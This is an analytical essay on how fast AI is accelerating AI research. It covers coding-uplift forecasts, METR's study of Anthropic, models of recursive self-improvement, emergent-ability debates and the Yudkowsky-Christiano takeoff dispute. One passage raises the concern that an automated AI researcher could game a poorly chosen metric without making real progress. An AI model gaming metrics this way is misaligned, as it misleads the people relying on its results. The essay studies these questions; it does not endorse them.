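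The other two parameters matter far more, and both are poorly known. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment based on METR's trial results, the fourfold figure from the staff survey and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI had sped up AI research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7. Kwa's calculation gives higher values. In its Cobb-Douglas version, eight times the code implies a coding uplift of 8x, or 2.7x after Rush's discounts.

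The doubling time is based on Anthropic's surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the group treated the gain as if it had taken about a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months because Greenblatt and Eli Lifland had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

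Later and broader surveys don't settle how fast uplift is growing. If uplift among Anthropic's staff rose from 4x in March to 12x in October, uplift minus one doubled every 3.7 months, but the polls asked different people. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain in value rose from 1.3x to between 1.4x and 2x in a year, a doubling time of at least seven months. Those workers were less specialised than Anthropic's and estimated value across their whole job.

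With the threshold fixed at 20x, the number of months to AC is:

| Coding uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| 8x | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The forecast is especially sensitive to small differences when uplift is low, because the formula depends on uplift minus one. The two groups in METR's second trial had central estimates of 1.04x and 1.22x, and at five months per doubling, the choice between them moves the forecast date of AC by a year. The formula can't be applied to METR's first trial, which found an uplift below 1, because uplift minus one is then negative, and a negative quantity can't grow exponentially into a positive one.

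### Why prefer uplift anyway?

Uplift appeals to the AI Futures Project because it has a clearer threshold and more nearly exponential growth, and also because the group doesn't have to choose the uplift at AC in its full model. The model assumes that coding tasks differ in difficulty and that the share AI can do follows an S-curve as capability rises. Present uplift shows how far along the curve AI is, and the doubling time shows how fast it is moving. The model uses both to find the capability at which AI can do every coding task, then calculates the uplift at that point.

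This is an advantage over guessing how long a time horizon an AC needs. It also reduces the importance of superexponential growth, which in the model only becomes pronounced shortly before AC. But although the new quantity has a clearer threshold, nobody can measure it well, whereas outsiders can measure time horizons. Until AI companies publish better data, the forecast will depend mainly on how far the group trusts people's impressions of their own productivity.

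It is also doubtful whether uplift will keep growing exponentially. An uplift of 2x means AI has halved the human time needed for a fixed amount of coding, and 20x means it has cut that time by 95%. If people must still spend a tenth of the original time deciding what the code should do and reviewing it, uplift can't exceed 10x, however fast AI writes the code.

Brendan Halstead suggests that developers may come to be limited mostly by whether they can trust an AI's judgment and intentions, which may improve more slowly than its technical skill. The present trend already reflects some of this problem, but uplift would slow if it became the main constraint. There is some evidence that judgment is improving too. Gentic.news reports that in Anthropic's tests of choosing the next step in a research session, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April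 2026. But choosing a good next step is easier than running a project for months, and a company would need to trust an AI with much more than next steps before it would rather lose its engineers than the AI.

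## How much faster is AI progress because of AI?

AI-attributable acceleration is broader than coding uplift because it covers everything an AI company does to improve its models. It is the pace of progress with AI's help, divided by the pace the same people and chips would achieve without it. At 2x, a company makes two years of progress in one. AI-attributable acceleration is the closest proxy for takeoff speed, which Ajeya Cotra describes as the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, made in each calendar year.

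The speedup from AI is also the hardest proxy to measure, because a company that uses AI can't observe how fast it would have progressed without it. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as they did a year ago. If hiring and better data would have raised the pace by 20% anyway, AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace would have dropped by 20% because the easy ideas had run out, AI multiplied it by 2/0.8, or 2.5.

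### What a 1.7x acceleration requires

To speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, AI must speed up researchers by much more. Suppose that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. At 1.7 times this pace, effective compute grows 15^1.7, or about 100-fold. AI's help with research doesn't add chips, so compute still supplies only a factor of five. Better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 20, which means efficiency must triple 2.7 times a year instead of once.

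Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A simple production function gives labour and experiments equal weight:

pace of algorithmic progress = (research labour)^0.5 × (experimental compute)^0.5,

with every quantity measured relative to its value without AI. If experimental compute stays at 1, a pace of 2.7 requires research labour of 2.7², or about 7.4. AI must make the researchers 7.4 times as productive to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7.

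The requirement depends on how fast algorithms were improving to begin with:

| Acceleration of overall progress | Labour uplift needed if efficiency normally grows 3x a year | If it normally grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3.0x | 2.3x |
| 1.7x | 7.4x | 4.8x |
| 2x | 12x | 7.3x |
| 3x | 35x | 19x |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, follows the same steps for a doubling of the overall pace. She estimates that algorithms must then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, she widens this to 2 to 3 times, then squares that range to get a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

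The exponent of 0.5 is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. A 1.7x acceleration requires an uplift of 4.2x if the exponent for labour is 0.7, and 28x if it is 0.3.

These uplifts apply to a researcher's whole job, including the judgement needed to choose experiments and interpret results. By Amdahl's law, any part of the job that AI can't speed up limits the uplift. Redwood Research calls this measure serial labour acceleration. A value of 4x means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it added.

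Keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose each tripling of efficiency makes the next one take 50% more labour, and ordinary hiring offsets one such increase a year. After a year with 2.7 triplings, the remaining 1.7 have doubled the labour needed, raising the required uplift from 7.4x to about 15x. Cotra adjusts for this effect more roughly and estimates that Anthropic now needs an uplift of perhaps 10x.

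The production function can also convert researcher uplift into a pace of progress. Thomas Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic in mid-2026 is a 2.5x researcher uplift from coding agents, which would speed up progress by only 1.2x to 1.3x. The 12x uplift that staff reported in October would speed it up by 2.0x to 2.5x. These speedups differ by less than the uplifts do, but the difference still matters a great deal for takeoff. There was little direct evidence of the pace until November.

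### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

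Anthropic gave METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models and past data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staff numbers. METR also saw team-by-team surveys of uplift, figures for spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information altogether.

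METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's figures in April already implied a similar ratio, 1.86 with the bend in the trend placed at Opus 4.5, but that estimate depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. METR was later able to add three unreleased models, which The Indian Express says finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Adding this half-year of models didn't lower the ratio, as it should have if Mythos Preview had been a single leap followed by a return to the old pace.

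The estimate still varies with the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across METR's alternative analyses, which included using different statistical methods or benchmarks and leaving out certain models. Rodriguez notes that almost all of these analyses came out near 2x.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4x, compared with 1.9x for Anthropic alone. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, so some of its later gain was catching up. Another is that Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did. If so, the rivals' scores would exaggerate their progress, and 1.9x would be a better estimate of Anthropic's actual acceleration. The first explanation matters more for a forecast because catching up gives only a one-time gain.

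METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. With the same 80% share, METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x for the total acceleration becomes 1.2x to 2.1x for the acceleration due to AI. This calculation ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

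METR, which had figures for training compute in many parts of Anthropic's work, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did train with more compute than before, but compute was also growing during the earlier period, so it could explain the acceleration only by growing faster. Such a change would have been hard to miss, because with efficiency growing threefold a year, compute would have had to grow 75-fold a year instead of fivefold to double the pace of progress by itself.

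Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted. It still thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's surveys fit that view, with an estimated coding uplift of only 1.25x seven months before the March 2026 poll. Even if that uplift had applied to all research labour, the production function would give an acceleration of about 1.05x.

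Part of METR's case for AI's role today is that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher also told METR that promising directions had emerged because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, although there are signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

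METR found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted METR's full report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

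### Did one large model cause the jump?

Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds an acceleration of about 1.4x. *Forecasting AI Futures' Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had similarly suggested, about Mythos Preview, that Anthropic's compute might be temporarily above its trend and that later models might return to a slower pace.

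A steady trend in compute can hide such a jump, because companies add compute in large steps. A company might train several models of similar size and then one that is ten times larger, without changing the average growth rate of its compute. METR's finding about compute therefore doesn't fully answer Ord's point.

Anthropic's earlier pace was 15.5 points a year, so a 1.9x acceleration would mean about 29 points a year and a 1.4x acceleration about 22. For Ord's correction to be right, the larger run would have to account for the difference of roughly 8 points, which is the whole gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But those models came out two months apart, and ordinary progress would have supplied two or three of those points. Some correction is reasonable, but Ord's looks a little too large.

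Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic didn't allow it to publish, not on the scores. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. His check is useful because he didn't need Anthropic's permission to publish it, but public data leave out the newest models.

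### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's estimates earlier in the year were lower. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but probably by less than 2x. It had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, and Infobae explains that METR's 1.9x is higher because it includes unreleased models.

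METR thinks Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR got 1.97x when it analysed Anthropic's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, that the company's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

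According to Cotra's summary of Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

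Four days later Anthropic agreed, at least formally. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress." In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says that this model probably does not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. Because the filing relies partly on expectations, it is weaker evidence of the current rate of progress than METR's study.

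In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

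### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI can double a company's rate of progress without starting a feedback loop that keeps accelerating it. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that models whether AI could contribute enough to AI research to sustain such a loop.

Better algorithms speed up AI progress by adding research labour, but finding them also makes further improvements harder to find. Suppose one round of better algorithms quadruples research labour while experimental compute stays fixed. If the pace of progress scales with labour to the power 0.5, the extra labour doubles it. If the same round makes further improvements three times as hard to find, the net pace falls to two thirds of its earlier level, and the feedback fades. If it makes them only 1.5 times as hard to find, the net pace rises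 by a third and the next round arrives sooner.

METR's assessment estimates the acceleration so far but doesn't show which of these cases applies, though it does make very weak feedback less likely. Cotra explains that if AI is the main cause, keeping up a doubled pace without faster growth in compute requires labour uplift to keep rising. AI's help must then have roughly kept up with the growing difficulty of research. METR allows that the acceleration may itself be increasing, but a year of data is too little to establish that.

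The evidence is also relevant to Naam's argument that AI is much less capable at real work than on benchmarks. He uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published anything as detailed. METR's estimate, too, is for well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that AI is now improving twice as fast on messy ones.

But the research behind Anthropic's scores was real work, with unclear goals, failed experiments and colleagues to consult. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, AI must already help greatly with that work, even if it would do poorly alone. The November evidence weakens this part of Naam's case most, but that conclusion depends on the 80% estimate, whose main support Anthropic redacted. Benchmarks can also miss progress on hard problems. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though models have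 begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

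## Why can smooth inputs produce abrupt forecasts?

A steady trend in the proxy can produce an abrupt forecast when the link function is steep, because a small rise in the proxy then produces a large rise in the target. In takeoff forecasts, the steepness usually comes from long tasks in which every step must be right, from the last part of a job that still needs people, from research that speeds up further research, or from AI prices that fall below the cost of human work.

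### When every step has to be right

Suppose a task has 50 steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability p^50:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s. If the agent completes each step with probability p, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, the agent can manage about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show progress slowing, because accuracy rises by nine points and then by less than one, but the task length grows about tenfold each time. Sinha and colleagues suspect that task length is the better guide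 to economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

In calendar time the change is less sudden. If the error rate halves at a steady pace, an agent needs about four and a half halvings to go from completing 10% of 50-step tasks to completing 90%. At four months per halving, which would match the recent growth of METR's time horizon, this takes 18 months. The rise from 10% to 90% takes just as long for 500-step tasks but begins 13 months later.

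Real agents don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of them were getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns. Accuracy per step fell during the task, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps.

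*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's original data on AI agents well. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If the horizon doubles every four months, agents would take about two years to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 99% of the time.

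But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. Ord has since changed his mind, and he concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

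*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success rate against task length can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a constant 50% chance per hour would give only 25% for two-hour tasks. The agent seems to fail less often in the second hour, even though its failure rate on each kind of task stays the same.

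Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to test whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. For five frontier models on METR's original tasks, the chance that both runs succeed was higher. This suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or that human working time is a loose measure of difficulty. On METR's newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The possibility that the tasks are a mixture of different kinds matters most for a forecaster, because agents could then master one kind quite suddenly even if their average success rate rises slowly.

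### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

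Flat scores across model sizes had already misled experts. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute and no major redesign.

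In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed apparent jumps in ability to the way answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with a probability of about p^L, so a steady rise in p looks like a jump when the answers are long. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by how much of each answer was wrong, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did slightly better than chance.

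Multiple-choice tests can also make smooth progress look abrupt. If there are two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 40% to 49% gains nothing, while a rise from 49% to 51% earns the whole point. Multiple-choice scoring and exact matching accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also made abilities appear to emerge in image models by choosing a harsh metric.

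Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six tasks, the models' loss was improving while their scores were still near chance. They had also argued that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only had to pick a category. But they couldn't tell from the loss when a jump would come.

Multiple-choice scores were still hard to predict from compute in 2024, when Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced them back to the underlying probabilities in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On a science test, the probability of the right answer rose closely with compute for about 90% of questions, but for only 40% when it was measured relative to the other options. A model that gives the right answer 40% on a four-option question is correct if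 the other three get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets 60%. Predicting a score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong answer too, and switching to a continuous score didn't remove that requirement.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported loss thresholds and found the same thresholds on two exam benchmarks with continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such jumps. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on sums longer than those in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher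 who trained only one model per size could see a jump when a run landed in the successful group. The two groups remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy.

These were very small models, and repeating the experiment with frontier models would cost far too much. Still, the result is evidence against treating a smooth average as a forecast for a particular model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that on most of the tasks it re-examined, scores jumped, varied erratically, showed no trend or got worse with scale. The pattern for a single task could also change with details of the experiment. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that, overall, well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

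A jump in a harsh metric can be real, and the 2023 paper doesn't show otherwise. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, and a program that is 98% correct may not run. When nobody will correct the output, whole-task success is the right measure of usefulness, and it can go from 0.5% to 61% while step reliability rises by nine points. Partial credit is a better measure when a person checks and repairs the work, as programmers often do with AI-written code. Full automation removes that person, so forecasts of it should use whole-task success.

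Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were right that a sharp change can still be predictable, which is useful to forecasters. Someone who knows how reliably an agent completes each step and how many steps the task has can calculate when whole-task success will rise. Both are hard to measure in practice. At 99.9% reliability, for example, a thousand test steps produce about one error, which is too few to distinguish an agent that completes 95% of 50-step tasks from one that completes 90%.

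### The last part of the job

By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction f of a job in negligible time and people do the rest at their old speed, the job gets faster by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating 90% of a 100-hour project leaves 10 hours of work, which makes the project ten times faster. Automating 99% makes it 100 times faster, and automating all of it removes the human limit on speed.

So if the automated share of AI research rose by one percentage point a month, research speed would double over the first 50 months, and it would also double in the single month when the share went from 98% to 99%. A forecaster who extends the share in a straight line therefore predicts a sudden takeoff at the end, and a small error in the final share greatly changes the result. Someone who thinks AI will get stuck at 95% of tasks should expect research to go 20 times faster, however good AI becomes at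 that 95%.

The formula assumes that a project needs every task in fixed proportions. Often it doesn't. A company with plenty of cheap code and few experienced researchers can run more automated tests and hold fewer design meetings. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility and is 0 for fixed proportions. If AI makes a fraction f of tasks 1,000 times as productive, and the company always divides its effort in the best way, research speeds up by

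[f × 1,000^(σ − 1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ − 1)),

or by 1,000^f if σ is exactly 1:

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 4x | 32x | 500x |
| 90% | 10x | 61x | 501x | 900x |
| 99% | 91x | 586x | 933x | 990x |
| 100% | 1,000x | 1,000x | 1,000x | 1,000x |

With fixed proportions, automating the last tenth of the tasks makes research about 100 times faster. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, it only doubles the speed, because most of the gain has already arrived. Easier substitution therefore shifts more of the speedup to the early part of automation.

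Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research as a whole. Anthropic's engineers now spend much of their effort reviewing AI-written code, which suggests that code can't easily replace review in the short run. Over several years, a company can redesign its work so that less of it needs review. Thomas Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code output gave almost the same uplift for elasticities from 0.5 to 2, so it doesn't determine the elasticity.

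Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy uses this kind of formula for both AI research and the wider economy. He also notes that once AI has automated a task, the task's share of total spending tends to shrink. The work people still do then takes up more of the budget, and the company or economy depends more heavily on the tasks AI can't yet do.

### Research that speeds up research

Feedback can make growth accelerate before AI reaches the last task. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much AI developers get out of a given number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms applies again, with E now standing for all research effort instead of only experimental compute:

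dA/dt = k × E^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here k is a constant, λ is the return to extra effort, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AIs do the research, better software lets the same chips do more of it. With effort proportional to A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal and slows down if λ is smaller. If the first doubling of A takes a year, small differences between λ and β have a large effect on the time needed for ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement:

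| λ − β | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 0 | none | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 years |

The main objection is that research also needs computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips. If labour and experiments contribute equally to effort and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies effort by only √2, and the exponent falls to 1 + λ/2 − β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, growth would accelerate if only labour mattered, but it slows when chips are fixed, and ten doublings take almost 17 years instead of 5.8.

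*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes one way around this limit. Better research taste yields more progress from each experiment, so AI that quickly gets better at choosing experiments could keep the loop accelerating without more chips or better coding. The outcome depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In its simulations, going from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but sometimes the acceleration fades until more compute arrives. Eli Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the chance of a fast takeoff, partly because companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three.

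The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 for related reasons. He agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, noting that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But he thinks the self-improvement loop needs AI to be good only at AI research, where developers can check progress with measures such as loss on unseen text or how fast a model masters a new video game. Methods developed for a narrow task also often work elsewhere, as the transformer did after it was introduced to improve translation.

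One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good metric is most of the work, because an AI will find ways to raise a bad one without making real progress. Patel's examples answer this only in part. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed, so an automated researcher that worked only on reducing loss could have missed most of that progress. He has better evidence on data. In his study with Jerry Han, the improvements in training data came mainly from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in the text's subject.

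Toby Ord disagrees with the overall forecast. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace doubled, but this doesn't show whether Ord or the forecast is right, because a company that is still adding chips can speed up even when λ/2 is smaller than β. The most useful evidence would be a long period in which progress kept accelerating while computing power for experiments stayed roughly constant.

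### When AI becomes cheaper than people

A steady fall in price can also cause a sudden change in what people buy. If AI now costs c for a task, a person costs w, and AI's price falls by a factor of g each year, the prices cross after

ln(c/w) / ln(g) years.

Suppose a task costs $900 with AI and $100 with a person, and the AI price falls threefold a year. The two prices are equal after two years. A buyer who cares only about price uses no AI after one year, when it costs $300, and only AI after three years, when it costs $33. The AI price follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart throughout, but AI revenue from the task jumps from zero to its full value when the prices cross.

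Failures change the date when AI becomes cheaper than a human worker. If the buyer can check each attempt and retry until one succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is the cost of an attempt plus a check, divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $1 and a check costs $20, AI is cheaper than a worker who charges $100 once its success rate exceeds 21%. The 50-step task reaches that rate when each step succeeds about 97% of the time, so automation could begin long before agents are reliable at the whole task.

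Retrying helps much less when an agent fails the same task every time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Some tasks are also hard to check. A reviewer may need almost as long to verify a subtle piece of research as to do it.

AI already costs less than a person for coding, about a hundredth as much by Benjamin Todd's estimate, yet companies still employ programmers. A further fall in price is unlikely to cause a sudden change there, because reliability and the tasks that still need people matter much more. A fall below the cost of human labor is more likely to cause an abrupt change in work that AI can do well but only with a great deal of computing power, though a chip shortage could delay it.

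### What smooths the change

A real job includes tasks of many lengths, and AI masters them at different times. Suppose a third of a job's tasks have 5 steps, a third have 50 and a third have 500. At step reliabilities of 90%, 99% and 99.9%, an agent completes 20%, 52% and 85% of all the tasks. Its success rate on the 50-step tasks alone rises more sharply, from 0.5% to 61% to 95%.

Measured success rates rise even more gradually. On the curve METR's method gives for GPT-5, the time horizon has to double about eight times for success on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%. If each doubling takes four months, the rise takes more than two and a half years, compared with 18 months for identical tasks with a constant error rate.

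Differences between companies smooth the price crossing in the same way. If a task costs some firms $30 and others $300, and AI's price falls threefold a year, AI becomes cheaper for the $30 firms about two years after it does for the $300 firms. Having several AI developers also makes progress smoother for the world than for any single developer. If training a very large model sometimes yields an ability and sometimes doesn't, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one company may jump ahead while the industry average rises gradually.

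Adoption takes time even when AI is better and cheaper. Firms have contracts to finish, staff to retrain and regulators to satisfy, and some customers want to deal with a person. If a quarter of the remaining firms switch each year, only 68% will have switched after four years.

These effects are weakest inside a leading AI company. It can use its own models without an outside customer's permission, its staff already know how to work with them, and it has strong reasons to adopt better models immediately. AI research still consists of varied tasks, so its automation may begin gradually, but slow adoption will do little to delay it. An abrupt forecast is therefore more plausible for AI research than for world output.

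Davidson's simulation has a similar pattern. The median time from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them is 4.3 years for AI research and 2.9 years for the whole economy. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it may already be able to do most AI research, and the faster research then shortens the time to full automation. Davidson's own estimates cover a wider range than the simulation's because the simulation leaves out sudden advances near AGI and delays in deployment. He gives a 10% chance that the economy's transition takes less than about four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years.

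## How much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from the choice of quantity?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about takeoff for several weeks in autumn 2021, in an exchange that MIRI (2021) began publishing that November. Both accepted that some quantity would rise smoothly all the way to superintelligence. They disagreed about which quantities would, and about whether a smooth curve would give people any warning.

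### Smooth on which curve?

Christiano expected the measures that people care about and work to improve, such as the economic value of AI, to stay close to their trends. He argued that before anyone built an AI that could transform the world, a slightly worse one would already have changed it a great deal. He offered to predict numbers for industries and benchmarks, such as the total value that machine translation adds. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone, with no period of much faster growth beforehand.

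One of Yudkowsky's best examples was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which broke the trend in Go even though most of its technology already existed. In 2014 Nick Bostrom had noted that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade at that rate, but AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Christiano replied that Go programs could improve so quickly because few people had put much effort into them before. He asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of the strength of chess programs over time. Chess programmers had competed for decades, which left fewer easy gains. On this view, a trend is reliable if many people are working hard to improve the quantity it measures.

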